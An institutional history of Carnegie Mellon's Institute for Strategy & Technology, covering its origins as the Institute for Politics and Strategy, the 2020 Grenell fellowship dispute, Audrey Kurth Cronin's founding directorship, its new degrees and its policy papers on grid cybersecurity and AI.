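# The Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology (CMIST): Founding, Mission and Institutional History

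## The predecessor: the Institute for Politics and Strategy, 2015 to 2021

The Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology (CMIST) is the part of Carnegie Mellon University, a private research university in Pittsburgh, that teaches political science and international relations. It also studies how new technologies, including artificial intelligence, change war, peace and security. The university launched it in 2023 under the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. *Exciting Arrivals* (Marcellus, 2023) explains that CMIST is an expansion of an older unit, the Institute for Politics and Strategy (IPS).

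Carnegie Mellon is divided into colleges and schools, each led by a dean. Three are part of the history of IPS: the School of Computer Science, the College of Engineering, and Dietrich College, which covers the humanities and social sciences. The deans report to the provost, the chief academic officer, who reports to the president. A department normally sits inside one college. A university-wide institute draws people and programs from several, even if a single college still handles its administration and awards most of its degrees.

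### A new institute in Dietrich College

IPS opened on July 1, 2015, inside Dietrich College, with Kiron Skinner as director. Skinner had taught at Carnegie Mellon since 1999, held a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and had advised the Defense Department on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She was best known as a scholar of Ronald Reagan. The details of the opening are what the college planned, because they come from a press release the university issued three months earlier, *Carnegie Mellon's Dietrich College To Create New Institute for Politics and Strategy* (Rea, 2015).

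Much of what IPS taught and ran existed already. The college brought these pieces together under one director:

- The undergraduate major in international relations and politics, along with two new minors.
- The Washington Semester Program, in which students from any field spend a semester living, working and studying in the capital. The Dietrich dean's office had run it until then.
- The Center for International Relations and Politics, which organized research and public events and which Skinner already directed.
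- Dietrich College's share of the Institute for Strategic Analysis, a joint venture with Engineering and Computer Science.
- Dietrich College's share of the Master of Information Technology Strategy (MITS), a degree in cybersecurity, decision-making and international security that the same three colleges ran together.

The last two items tied the institute to engineers and computer scientists from the start. The Institute for Strategic Analysis handled Carnegie Mellon's consulting with American defense, intelligence and diplomatic officials, who wanted access to the university's experts in computing, cybersecurity, robotics and communications. In *Kiron Skinner to Lead the New Institute for Strategic Analysis*, a notice in JBHE, a journal on Black Americans in higher education, Skinner said that Carnegie Mellon was explaining the basic science that determines what policy can achieve, not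 "entering into policy debates."

Three senior professors joined Skinner on an executive committee: Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, and the economists Allan Meltzer and Mark Kamlet. Kamlet, a former provost, later chaired the inquiry into IPS's most disputed appointment and then ran the institute.

### University-wide status and the State Department

In February 2018 the university raised IPS from a unit of one college to a university-wide institute, governed jointly by the deans of Dietrich College, Engineering and Computer Science (Carnegie Mellon University, *Institute for Politics and Strategy Elevated to University-Wide Status*, 2018). The change affected oversight more than teaching. Dietrich College continued to grant the degrees, including a newer accelerated master's in international relations and politics, except for the MITS, which the School of Computer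 Science granted.

Five years before it added "technology" to the institute's name, the university was already describing IPS's research, teaching and Washington work as being at the intersection of policy, national security, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. That description comes from a sentence thanking donors and isn't accompanied by any AI project, so it is better evidence of how the university presented IPS than of what its scholars were producing. MITS is stronger evidence of the institute's involvement in technology, since it was an operating degree program with core courses in computer science and engineering.

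Skinner joined the State Department on September 4, 2018 as director of policy planning, the office that works on long-range strategy, and as senior adviser to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. Carnegie Mellon University's *State Department Selects Skinner as Senior Policy Advisor* (2018) gives the date but names no acting director for IPS, and it remains unclear who ran the institute in her absence. According to Guza's *Carnegie Mellon appointment of ex-Trump cabinet member Richard Grenell draws criticism* (2020), Skinner took leave from the university and served for a year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made her a visiting fellow after the State Department post and still (or again) called her the director of IPS. By June 2020 she was back on campus in that role.

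### The Grenell fellowship

On June 11, 2020, IPS announced Richard Grenell as a new senior fellow. He had just finished two years as President Trump's ambassador to Germany and had spent part of 2020 as acting director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the American intelligence agencies. *Richard Grenell joins IPS as a Senior Fellow* (Brink, 2020) describes his planned work as projects about "the new Europe" and the campaign to decriminalize homosexuality around the world. Gifts to IPS funded the post, a staff position for one academic year with no teaching.

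Students objected within days. In the petition *Rescind Richard Grenell's Senior Fellow Position*, a group of IPS undergraduates and alumni complained about Grenell's conduct as a diplomat, his insults to opponents and how he got the job. The university had frozen hiring in March because of the pandemic. They suspected favoritism because Grenell had no doctorate, no research record and, in their view, no clear role, and because Skinner knew him from the State Department. They asked IPS to withdraw the offer, reform its hiring and set up a student advisory board. The undergraduate student senate circulated its own letter, which cited Grenell's ties to far-right European parties and misinformation he had posted about COVID-19. Pittsburgh City Paper's *CMU responds to criticism of hiring former Trump cabinet member Richard Grenell* quoted the letter at length.

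Skinner defended the appointment on grounds of intellectual diversity. In a statement on June 14, she said that IPS welcomed people of all political views and that she had invited Grenell "in the spirit of intellectual freedom" (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *CMU receives backlash over the naming of a senior fellow*, 2020). The provost, James Garrett, defended it in an email to the faculty as "a clear case of academic freedom for Dr. Skinner" and reported that the three supervising deans agreed (Garrett, 2020). He argued that the same freedom protects every dean and department head who makes an appointment and every professor who invites a speaker, so restricting it once would put all of them at risk.

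Faculty and staff responded with an open letter to the president, Farnam Jahanian. About 200 people had signed by June 23, roughly three-quarters of them faculty, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Letter from 200 faculty, staff urge CMU to withdraw Richard Grenell's appointment*. The count later passed 250, including doctoral candidates, and Pittsburgh City Paper's *Over 200 CMU faculty and staff sign open letter voicing concern* noted that no signer came from IPS. The signers objected to Grenell's meeting with the Alternative for Germany party, his sexist remarks on social media, past financial conflicts they said he had not disclosed, and what they saw as a failure to vet him. The organizers added that Carnegie Mellon already employed honest conservatives and had room for more.

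The signers replied to Garrett that academic freedom covers what a scholar teaches, writes and says, and perhaps whom a scholar invites to speak. Hiring is different, they argued, because it creates a contract and an affiliation with the university. Garrett's warning about precedent holds only if appointments belong with speech and scholarship, and on that point the signers had the stronger argument. Carnegie Mellon University's *Final Report of the Commission on Academic Freedom and Freedom of Expression* (2022), from a commission Garrett later chaired, defines academic freedom as the right to choose one's topics of teaching and research and to take part in governing the university without reprisal. That definition doesn't mention making appointments, and only a very broad reading of "governing" would include it.

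On June 25, Jahanian qualified the provost's account, saying that the deans had reviewed the appointment only because of the pandemic's financial restrictions. He appointed three senior professors, Kamlet (as chair), Denise Rousseau and Randy Bryant, to a special committee to check whether IPS had followed university policy. They interviewed Skinner, her staff, the deans and the provost, and reviewed the offer letter, the relevant policies, letters from both sides, and Grenell's television interviews and posts.

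Carnegie Mellon University (2020) published the outcome on August 20 in a memo from Jahanian, with the committee's report attached. The committee found that everyone had followed the existing procedures, and Jahanian affirmed that Skinner had the discretion to make the appointment. But the committee judged the tone of many of Grenell's communications "dismissive and disrespectful of the opinions of others", though it doubted whether a university could expect an outsider to have followed academic norms before arriving. It thought that the title of senior fellow lent Grenell some of Carnegie Mellon's reputation, and that hiring high-profile public figures might call for extra scrutiny. It made Skinner responsible for holding him to university policy from then on.

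The finding on procedure leaves much of the signers' complaint unanswered, because the complaint was largely about the rules themselves. Where the rules leave a temporary appointment to a director's discretion, a director who uses that discretion has followed them. Jahanian in effect conceded that the question was still open when he asked the broader commission whether heads of departments and institutes should keep such wide freedom to appoint fellows and visitors without further review.

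### From the election to the change of director

The presidential election of November 2020 reopened the dispute. Grenell campaigned for Trump, alleged fraud in Nevada, and posted an old photograph of Joe Biden without a mask as if it were recent. After 180 students and more than 30 student organizations wrote to complain, Jahanian (2020) published a long reply. He called the claim about the photograph "completely inaccurate" and cited election officials on the security of the vote, but said the First Amendment protected Grenell's personal opinions. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private universities, but Carnegie Mellon had chosen to give its members similar protection.

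It was harder to say whether Grenell had broken the university's code of conduct, which applied to employees "when they are working for the university". If a fellow is valued for his standing as a political figure, it is unclear whether his political posts are separate from his job. Jahanian left Skinner and the academic leadership to monitor the matter. The commission later proposed that the code cover people when they act in a professional capacity, not merely because they are employees. Jahanian did side with the students on one point, an IPS invitation to an event with Grenell that barred participants from commenting about the event on social media. The administration had IPS replace the invitation.

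On January 6, 2021, less than an hour after rioters broke into the US Capitol, IPS issued a press release congratulating Grenell on an award from Trump and a seat on the US Holocaust Memorial Council. The university's spokesman told Pittsburgh City Paper that the central administration had not known about the release beforehand and considered it "inappropriate and potentially inflammatory". Officials raised this with Skinner, and the release was removed.

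Skinner's emails to colleagues afterward drew more attention than the release. The Chronicle of Higher Education obtained the emails, which by some estimates went to 100 or more people, according to an extract in NAICU's *'Many People Are Seeing Different Facts'*. Skinner wrote that "fraud happens in all elections", admitted "process fouls" over the timing of the release, and denied that Grenell could have influenced events at the Capitol. Some readers took the emails as sympathy for people who rejected the election result. In an interview with Erdley (2021), in *Controversy over comments on election, Capitol attack rocks debate at Carnegie Mellon*, Skinner said that others had misconstrued her, that she had never questioned the integrity of the election, and that she wanted IPS to sponsor research on the events of the past year. The same day, Jahanian, Garrett and many deans condemned the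 insurrection and its incitement as outside protected political speech, without mentioning Grenell. This account of the emails relies on press reports, whereas the university's own memos are available for the 2020 committee and the November reply.

The broader commission, at work since December 2020, finished its report in April 2022, and Jahanian shared it with the campus that October, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing the Academic Freedom and Freedom of Expression Implementation Steering Committee* (2022). Its members included Kamlet, Rousseau and the dean of Dietrich College. The members wanted to change hiring as little as possible because, of the many thousands of people the university had hired over several decades, they counted no more than a handful who had caused serious trouble over speech. They considered the approach of Harvard's Kennedy School, where a staff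 committee vets controversial candidates, and decided that the drawbacks and the potential for abuse could outweigh the benefit. They recommended only that no single person should make an appointment without input from others. This rule probably would not have stopped Grenell's fellowship, which three deans and the provost had let through.

By then Skinner was no longer director. In February 2022, when the university opened a search for a new director, Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing the Search for the Director of CMU's Institute for Politics* (2022) thanked Kamlet for serving as interim director over "the last several months", which puts the end of Skinner's directorship in 2021. Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Kiron Skinner Named Taube Professor of International Relations and Politics* announced that she would join its faculty in California in August 2022. No stated reason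 for her departure from the directorship has come to light, and the fact that she left after the Grenell dispute does not establish that the dispute was the cause.

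## The founding of CMIST: what the university announced, 2022 to 2023

CMIST began with a search for a new director of IPS. The provost, James Garrett, opened the worldwide search on February 2, 2022, in a campus memo, Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing the Search for the Director of CMU’s Institute* (2022). Garrett described IPS as an interdisciplinary unit for research on subjects such as international relations, decision science and national security. The new director would oversee research and teaching, find partners elsewhere on campus and help make IPS "a world-class entity". Garrett didn't mention artificial intelligence, cybersecurity or any other technology, so it is unclear from the memo whether the plan for an institute about emerging technology existed yet.

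Garrett chaired the search committee. Three of its nine other members came from Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. The rest were the deans of Dietrich College and the business school, the head of the RAND Corporation's Pittsburgh office, the university's associate vice president for government relations, an assistant teaching professor from IPS, and Kamlet, who stayed on as interim director until the search ended. No members came from Engineering or Computer Science, although the deans of those two colleges had helped govern IPS since 2018. A search firm, Isaacson, Miller, helped find candidates.

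Audrey Kurth Cronin joined the university on January 1, 2023. Garrett announced her appointment as director to the campus on August 15, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin Named Director of the Carnegie Mellon Institute* (2023). By his account, she had spent the time since her arrival setting up CMIST as a research institute for the whole university. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Fellow in International Relations and Political Science*, an advertisement for a two-year post starting in August 2023, still used the institute's old name, IPS.

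### An existing unit under a new name

Cronin's title was "founding director", although the unit she took over had existed since 2015. Garrett wrote in the August memo that CMIST was "formerly known as the Institute for Politics and Strategy". A month later Marcellus wrote that it "remains" the university's home for political science. The Washington Semester Program and the MITS degree both carried over. Cronin founded a program of work, with a name to match, inside the existing organization. The old name still appears in places. APSIA's *Member Profile*, on the website of an association of international affairs schools, has the new name in its heading but still describes what students can expect "at IPS".

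The new name lasted only a few months, though the initials stayed the same. In August Garrett called the unit the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security and Technology. Carnegie Mellon University's *Multiple Faculty Lines, International Relations & Emerging Technologies*, an advertisement for several professorships with a review of applications starting on October 23, 2023, used the same name. The college changed "Security" to "Strategy" in its story about Cronin, Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology*, and an editor's note dates the correction to December 6, 2023.

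The exact date of the name change is hard to determine because someone apparently edited older web pages afterward. In the institute's 2023 news list, an item from May already uses "Strategy & Technology", three months before Garrett announced the institute under the other name. The editing was also inconsistent. Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology* (2023), an archive entry, has the later name in its headline and the earlier one in the sentence below it. The name most likely changed in autumn 2023, and no later than December 6.

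No stated reason for the change has been found. The editor's note gives none, and no item in the institute's news from that autumn announces or explains the new name. The institute may have chosen "strategy" because the word was in the IPS name, or because it can suggest something broader than "security", namely how a state or a group uses its means to get what it wants, but this is a guess. The college doesn't seem to have worried much about the distinction, since its review of the year, Carnegie Mellon University's *New Education and Research Initiatives* (2023), calls Cronin Trustees Professor of Security and Technology in the text and of Strategy and Technology in the caption.

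### Cronin's career

Cronin came from American University in Washington, where she had taught since 2016. She was the founding director of its Center for Security, Innovation and New Technology from 2019 to 2022, according to American University's *Former CSINT Team Members*. Earlier, she had founded and run a graduate program in international security at George Mason University.

She had also moved in and out of government. Her first job was in the commercial office of the American embassy in Moscow, according to Johnson's *Women at the Forefront of Technology, Policy and Society*. She later wrote strategy documents in the Pentagon's policy office. As a terrorism specialist at the Congressional Research Service, she advised members of Congress after the attacks of September 11, 2001. At the National War College, where senior officers and officials study strategy, she directed the core course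 on war and statecraft. Cronin told Johnson that she took these jobs, at some risk to her academic career, because she wanted to know what it meant to carry out scholars' ideas.

The center at American University looks like a model for CMIST. Cronin described it in American University's *A More Secure Future* as "dedicated to maximizing the benefits of innovation and minimizing the risks", and she wanted it to give the social sciences and humanities a bigger role in debates about technology. At Carnegie Mellon she said the goal was to build bridges between disciplines "to reduce risks, maximize benefits". Cronin probably brought much of the new purpose with her, since the wording is almost the same, the first version of the new institute's name was close to the center's, and the 2022 search memo did not mention technology. However, no document records who proposed the new purpose, and IPS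 had been advertising an interest in cybersecurity and AI since 2018.

### The argument of "Power to the People"

Cronin set out the thinking behind that purpose in her book *Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* (2020). She wanted to know why some technologies spread to terrorists and insurgents while others, sometimes better ones, do not. Her answer starts with who has access to a technology. In a "closed" technological revolution, governments or scientific elites control access, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons. In an "open" one, anybody can buy the technology, pass it on and find new uses for it.

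The argument rests on two long case studies, and *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) reviews both and includes a reply from Cronin. The first is about dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented to give industry a safer and stronger explosive. Armies judged it too unstable for long-range artillery, but mines and railroads relied on it, and governments were reluctant to restrict something so useful. Imitators produced as many as 125 varieties. In the first wave of modern terrorism, Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists built bombs with this commercial product.

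The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology, which the Soviet Union under Stalin kept secret even from its allies. Khrushchev then used it to win friends and earn money, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their conflicts with states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She treats the rifle as one neglected cause of that rise among several. The figures can't support a stronger claim because decolonization and the Cold War happened in the same years.

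Cronin draws on these cases for what she calls lethal empowerment theory, a way to predict which new technologies violent groups will adopt. They are likely to choose technologies that are cheap, easy to use and easy to carry, especially if these also serve several purposes and make a striking symbol. Small drones fit this description well. In one of her examples, University of Virginia students printed a drone and steered it with an Android phone; printing one took about thirty hours and cost less than $2,500.

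Deborah Avant, a political scientist at the University of Denver, admired the book's history but doubted its theory. She argued that the features that make a technology attractive to terrorists also make it useful to climate activists or people writing apps to fight a pandemic. She thought Cronin trusted states too much, given what they do with drones and social media, and paid too little attention to the companies and civic groups that help govern technology. Cronin replied that her subject was how non-state groups innovate, and that the book describes plenty of abuses by governments. She wrote that democracies need a "middle way" between authoritarian control and America's laissez-faire approach. Her reply answers the complaint about states fairly well, but does less to address Avant's practical worry about how officials with little technical knowledge could regulate such technologies without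 preventing their good uses.

The book helps explain why a scholar of terrorism would want to work at a university known for engineering. If today's dangerous technologies come out of open commercial and academic work, decisions in a laboratory can affect security long before any government takes an interest. Cronin drew that conclusion in her interview with Johnson: "Responsible scientists cannot just leave strategy to the policymakers". CMIST's remit is wider than the book's, since it also covers armies and rivalry between governments.

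### The mission, phrase by phrase

The core of the mission statement was in place before the institute had settled on a name. Carnegie Mellon University's *Special Assistant to the Director*, an undated job advertisement from when the institute's name used "Security and Technology", describes CMIST as devoted to "the wise development, use, and governance of new and emerging technologies". The university wrote this and the later versions to attract staff, students and partners, so they are good evidence of what it wanted CMIST to do but not of what CMIST has done.

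"Development, use, and governance" covers the whole life of a technology, from the laboratory to the rules about who may deploy it. CMIST has the least direct influence over development. Its researchers are mainly social scientists, so they can affect how technology is designed only if engineers elsewhere in the university listen to them. "Governance" doesn't specify who governs, which could be Congress, the Pentagon, companies or an international body, and Avant's criticism of the book applies here too.

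"Wise" is the vaguest word in the statement. Cronin's line about reducing risks and maximizing benefits comes closest to defining it, but doesn't help when those goals conflict, as they often will in this field. A drone that keeps American soldiers out of danger may also make a strike easier to order, or push a rival to build its own. The university also promises attention to both "national and international security", which can conflict too.

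In 2023 the formula ended by describing the technologies as changing "the national and international security landscape". On the current homepage, Carnegie Mellon University describes them as "changing war and peace". The change is mostly stylistic, since the special assistant's job already involved research on technologies "in war and peace".

CMIST's method is political science. Its homepage describes a "political science lens", and its page for students, *CMU's Home for Political Science and International Relations*, refers to applying "the tools of political science" to everything from AI to biotechnology. This approach shaped hiring: the autumn 2023 advertisement asked for scholars in political science, international relations and related disciplines who had an established interest in technology. Yet the university also promised analysis of the ethical, social and economic effects of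 technology, which is more than political scientists can normally cover alone.

In another job advertisement, Carnegie Mellon University gave a second purpose for creating CMIST, which was to raise the university's "thought leadership and global profile", and it linked the institute's work to the university's influence in Washington. Many universities want this from a policy institute, but the aim could become awkward at CMIST, because the institute's subject includes technologies that the university develops, and it might sometimes be wise to hold one back.

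### Dietrich College and the "Team of Teams"

Because CMIST needs engineers and computer scientists it does not employ, its place in the university matters. The institute calls itself a "Team of Teams". On its website Carnegie Mellon University names ten partners:

- Five colleges and schools: Computer Science, Engineering, Dietrich, Heinz and the Tepper School of Business.
- Four more specialized units: CyLab, which works on security and privacy, the Software Engineering Institute, the Block Center, and the Engineering and Public Policy program.
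- The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center.

The list of partners is loose. It includes Dietrich, which houses the institute, and the page doesn't mention shared budgets, joint appointments or what any partner has agreed to do. The institute's roster of faculty affiliates is somewhat better evidence of real ties because it names professors of computer science, machine learning and chemical engineering, though an affiliation can also involve very little.

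CMIST formally belongs to one college. Garrett called it "an academic unit in the Dietrich College" in the August memo, and under the 2022 search memo the dean of Dietrich was to appoint the director and receive the director's reports. Richard Scheines, the dean at the time, acknowledged the arrangement in the college's announcement but said CMIST "will in every sense be a cross-university, interdisciplinary institute". The recruiting firm Diversified Search Group announced in *Cassidy Sugimoto* that Sugimoto, a scholar of information science and science policy, would be the next dean from July 2026. Cronin was still CMIST's director that October, when *The Power of Principles* (Fixter, 2026) reported on one of the institute's public events.

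The phrase "in every sense" was too strong. IPS had reported to three deans from 2018. Garrett still mentioned three in June 2020 but only one by February 2022, and no announcement of a change has been found. The three deans may have kept some role that isn't mentioned in the later memos. Based on what the university published, though, IPS had a stronger claim to be a cross-university institute in 2018 than CMIST did in 2023.

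The older arrangement had not obviously worked better. All three deans had allowed the Grenell fellowship, and a director who answers to one dean at least knows whom to ask for a decision. But under the new one, Engineering and Computer Science, the colleges whose work CMIST most needs, have no stated role in running it, so their involvement depends on how many of their professors want to join.

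## Staff, teaching and policy work since 2023: what the institute has done

CMIST's online directory is the best record of the institute's overall size and of which engineers and computer scientists have taken part, though its headings need some explanation.

### Who works at CMIST

In February 2026 CMIST listed 13 "core faculty". By the end of April Carnegie Mellon University listed 28 "faculty".

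| Heading | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 13 (core) | 28 |
| Faculty affiliates | 9 | 10 |
| Staff | 15 | 15 |
| Distinguished fellows | 3 | 3 |
| National Security Fellows | 4 | 3 |
| Other fellows | 10 | 12 |

The increase from 13 to 28 listed faculty in eleven weeks almost certainly overstates the institute's growth. The April heading was broader and included people such as Mieke Eoyang, a visiting professor. The February directory was also out of date, since it still named the previous year's military fellows. Thirteen is therefore a rough figure for the long-term core in 2025, and 28 is probably closer to the number of people who teach there in some capacity. Even the core included Baruch Fischhoff, whose title is in the Department of Engineering and Public Policy.

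CMIST's affiliates are professors and researchers employed elsewhere in the university. They include Lorrie Cranor, who directs CyLab; Hoda Heidari and Rayid Ghani from machine learning; and Gabe Gomes from chemical engineering. Counting them as staff would credit CMIST with research it neither commissions nor manages. Some affiliates do occasionally take part in its work. The computer scientists Jeff Schneider and Mahadev Satyanarayanan have both spoken at CMIST events, and Costa Samaras, who runs the university's energy institute, advised on one of its papers.

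The 15 staff are mostly administrators. Four of them are also listed under leadership, so adding up the headings counts them twice. Cronin, still the director in October 2026, has two deputies, Emily Half for academic affairs and Rafael López for security policy studies. The other leaders are Harry Krejsa, the director of studies, and Jess Regan, the chief strategy and marketing officer.

Most of the other fellows are non-resident and have their main jobs elsewhere, but several have written CMIST's policy papers. In August 2026, *CMIST's Continued Growth* (Marcellus, 2026) announced three more: Ashley Deeks, a law professor who studies secrecy and AI in government; Kate McMahon, a specialist in battery supply chains; and Andrew Scott, a former White House and CIA official.

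### New degrees beside old ones

On February 1, 2024, CMIST (2024) announced a Bachelor of Science in Political Science, Security, and Technology, a minor in the same subject, and a minor in American politics and law. It continues to offer its older major in international relations and political science.

The graduate equivalent, a master's degree, followed that November. CMIST's *Master of Science in Security, Technology, and International Relations (MS STAIR)* describes a 12-month program. Students spend two semesters in Pittsburgh studying policy analysis methods, security and new technologies, then a summer in Washington as interns.

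MS STAIR trains people who will work with engineers, whereas many graduates of MITS, the information technology degree that CMIST inherited, become engineers or data scientists themselves. According to CMIST's *Master of Information Technology Strategy (MITS)*, applicants to MITS must be able to program in Python, C, C++ or Java, must understand algorithms, and should have taken a course in machine learning. Students specialize in data analysis, information security, software systems, or technology strategy and governance. They finish the degree in teams of four to six, each solving a problem for a company or other organization. Applicants to MS STAIR must show analytical and collaborative skills and a "technical interest and vocabulary", but programming is not required.

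The degrees CMIST has created since 2023 have not brought it closer to the engineers than IPS already was, which matters for its claim to work across the university. They are political science degrees about technology, a sensible thing for a political science unit to offer. MITS draws on eleven departments in three colleges, more than any other program the institute runs, but it dates from the IPS years.

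Some evidence suggests that the new programs are running as planned. MS STAIR students were taking part in workshops by September 2025, according to CMIST's news list, and in autumn 2026 Katharina Best, a RAND researcher who had joined as a lecturer, was teaching their methods course. A record 29 undergraduates did research for credit in spring 2025. No enrollment figures for the two new degrees were found, so demand for them is hard to judge.

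The Washington Semester Program continues, and CMIST is adding a one-week version for spring break 2027. CMIST also built a three-day online introduction to AI at the request of the US Coast Guard's intelligence branch. The course reached between 250 and 500 officers and enlisted leaders from Coast Guard and Navy intelligence. It covered what AI is, how it affects national security, and where the United States stands in competition with other countries.

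### The Washington office and "Sun Shield"

CMIST has an office on Capitol Hill, across from the Capitol and next to the Supreme Court. Students use it during their internships. Krejsa leads the policy work there. He came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, where he led the writing of the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy.

Krejsa's first paper for the institute is dated January 2025. *CMIST Ushers in New Era of Policy Leadership*, Carnegie Mellon's February announcement of the paper, said that it "inaugurates CMIST’s role as a policy think tank". Until then the institute had mainly taught, done academic research and hosted speakers. Krejsa described the new job as connecting Carnegie Mellon's research with what policymakers care about.

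*Sun Shield* (Krejsa, 2025) starts from a threat that American officials had already made public. Chinese state hackers, including a group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, have broken into the networks of American utilities and other essential services, and they appear to be preparing to cause disruption during a war over Taiwan. They can get in partly because power grid operators took switches and sensors designed to work offline and later connected them to the internet. Many of those devices cannot receive security updates.

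Krejsa says clean energy equipment is different because its makers designed it around software. He gives three examples. Smart inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current the grid uses, and can disconnect themselves when they detect a problem. Large batteries store power and release it on command. Virtual power plants use software to coordinate thousands of small batteries, panels and appliances as one power station. A grid built from such parts could isolate a damaged section and keep the rest running, and its owners could patch new weaknesses as they learned of them.

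Krejsa accepts that more software also gives hackers more to attack, and that China makes much of the equipment. He concludes that a badly managed transition would magnify the grid's weaknesses. He asks for a national strategy for the security of clean energy, closer cooperation between energy companies and security agencies, and a better way to judge which technologies carry the most risk. The third request became the subject of CMIST's most developed paper a year later.

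### From clean energy to AI

The next two papers have AI in their titles. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025), published in July, examined AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Thomas Şerban von Davier works at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so the paper was the kind of partnership with technical researchers that CMIST had promised. It started from the falling cost of building and running AI models, which makes it practical to use many specialized agents alongside large cloud systems. This raises new questions about cybersecurity and control of data. The paper recommended more electrical capacity, support for open-source AI, common protocols for agents, and incentives for AI that runs on local devices.

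Later in 2025, Krejsa argued in the paper *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that electricity has become "the strategic chokepoint" in competition over AI, because computing power depends on it. Data centers are driving the largest expansion of the grid in decades, which is a chance to build security in from the start, but they also make the grid a more tempting target. Krejsa expected the danger to spread as companies use more of their computing to run models for users, since that work needs smaller data centers closer to cities.

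Much of this repeats the argument of "Sun Shield", with demand from AI replacing climate change as the reason. The three lines of effort are nearly the same, but "clean energy" has become "modern energy". In January Krejsa had ranked climate change beside conflict with China as an existential threat to Americans' way of life, but he left it out of the later paper's main text. The same change of wording appears in his author biography, where the national security priorities he set are now for "modern energy" instead of "clean energy". The change of administration in Washington that January probably explains these changes, though he doesn't give a reason. He could drop the climate argument without inconsistency because the security argument doesn't depend on it, but the title makes the paper sound more like a study of AI than it is.

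The paper is also weak evidence that CMIST brings the university's research to policymakers. Its eight endnotes cite government bodies, an energy newsletter, news reports, a Chinese policy document and an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, but no research from Carnegie Mellon. The paper seems to draw more on Krejsa's experience in government.

Two other publications are more closely connected to Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment. Jamie Morgan, a non-resident fellow, applied the idea to American allies in Asia in *Harnessing Innovation*. She argued that drones, decentralized communications and planning software could help these allies deter an attack, through the same features that worried Cronin when insurgents had them. She also argued that export rules from the Cold War keep such tools from reaching the allies in time.

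In a commentary, Krejsa and two non-resident fellows, John Costello and Phoebe Benich, warned that cheap Chinese AI models were winning over developing countries, as Huawei's telecommunications equipment had done. They wanted the United States to back affordable American open-source models. Their proposal is harder to reconcile with Cronin's warnings about open technologies, since anyone can download and alter such models. Krejsa has since described the problem as a "paradox" of concentrated foundations and diffused power that CMIST intends to study. The commentary and "Agents of Change" both favor openness, mainly because of competition with China.

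### "Electrotech Moneyball" as an example of the method

CMIST's *Electrotech Moneyball* appeared on May 12, 2026, in partnership with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank in Washington. Krejsa wrote it with Benich, who had worked on energy cybersecurity at the White House, and Emma Stewart, who leads a center on the security of digital energy technology at Idaho National Laboratory.

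*Electrotech Moneyball*, by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, is about the "electrotech stack", their name for the batteries, power electronics, motors, chips and software that let computers control electricity. The same parts go into data centers, electric cars, drones and weapons. China dominates much of the supply. It accounted for two-thirds of the world's inverter shipments in 2024 and 74 percent of exports of battery packs and components in 2023. The United States can't replace all of this quickly, and banning all Chinese parts would stall construction that AI companies and everyone else are waiting for. The paper therefore considers where limited money and attention would do the most good. Its title refers to the way a poor sports team competes by spending only where the return is unusually high.

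They separate two dangers that political debate often treats as one. The first is that China stops selling solar panels. Panels already on roofs would keep working, and the damage would build up over months as new projects stalled. The second is that an attacker takes over the software that controls thousands of batteries, which could cause immediate damage. This is possible because manufacturers keep remote access to their products for updates and repairs. In December 2025, Russian hackers attacked more than thirty energy facilities connected to Poland's grid, targeting the control equipment and remote connections rather than the panels or generators.

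The framework puts each technology through three tests:

1. **Urgency.** How fast is the country installing it, and how soon will costs and standards make it hard to switch suppliers?
2. **Risk and the chance to reduce it.** How much depends on the component, could a foreign maker or hacker attack through it, and how far would the damage spread?
3. **Industrial advantage.** Would making it at home also help other industries, such as defense, robotics and computing?

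The answers place a component in one of three tiers. Tier 1 components need tight domestic control, with limits on buying from adversaries. Tier 2 components can come from trusted allies such as Japan, South Korea or the European Union. Buyers can get Tier 3 components from anywhere in the world, as long as they test the products and know their origin.

Large battery systems score high on all three tests. The paper projected that they would make up 28 percent of new US power plant capacity in 2026. They link generation, storage and dispatch (deciding when to release power), and the skills needed to build them also apply to vehicles and military equipment. The paper puts the system as a whole in Tier 1, along with the battery management system, the software and electronics that control charging and communicate with the grid. It places the chemical cells, or "electrolyte goo", closer to Tier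 3, because a secure management system can act as a "firebreak" between them and the grid.

Solar panels are just as urgent but much less risky. A panel has no software or network connection, and an attacker would need to control a great many of the attached inverters to disturb the grid. Competing with China on the price of ordinary panels would also bring little advantage elsewhere. The paper places panels in Tier 2 "at most", because the main problem is dependence on one supplier.

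The distinction between controls and commodity parts is the paper's most useful idea. Laws about "batteries" or "inverters" treat very different components alike, and the paper shows how a narrower rule could be safer and cheaper. The ranking is less rigorous than the title implies. Moneyball is known for its use of statistics, but the framework has no scores, no weights and no rule for what to do when the tests give conflicting results.

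Panels may belong in Tier 2 because China dominates their supply, but China also dominates batteries, and battery cells end up near Tier 3. The third test makes that low ranking harder to explain, since the paper describes battery manufacturing as unusually valuable to other industries. The cells rank low only if cybersecurity counts for more than supply and industrial advantage. That may be the right priority in the short term, and the paper does treat supply as a separate, slower problem, but another analyst could apply the same tests and rank the cells differently.

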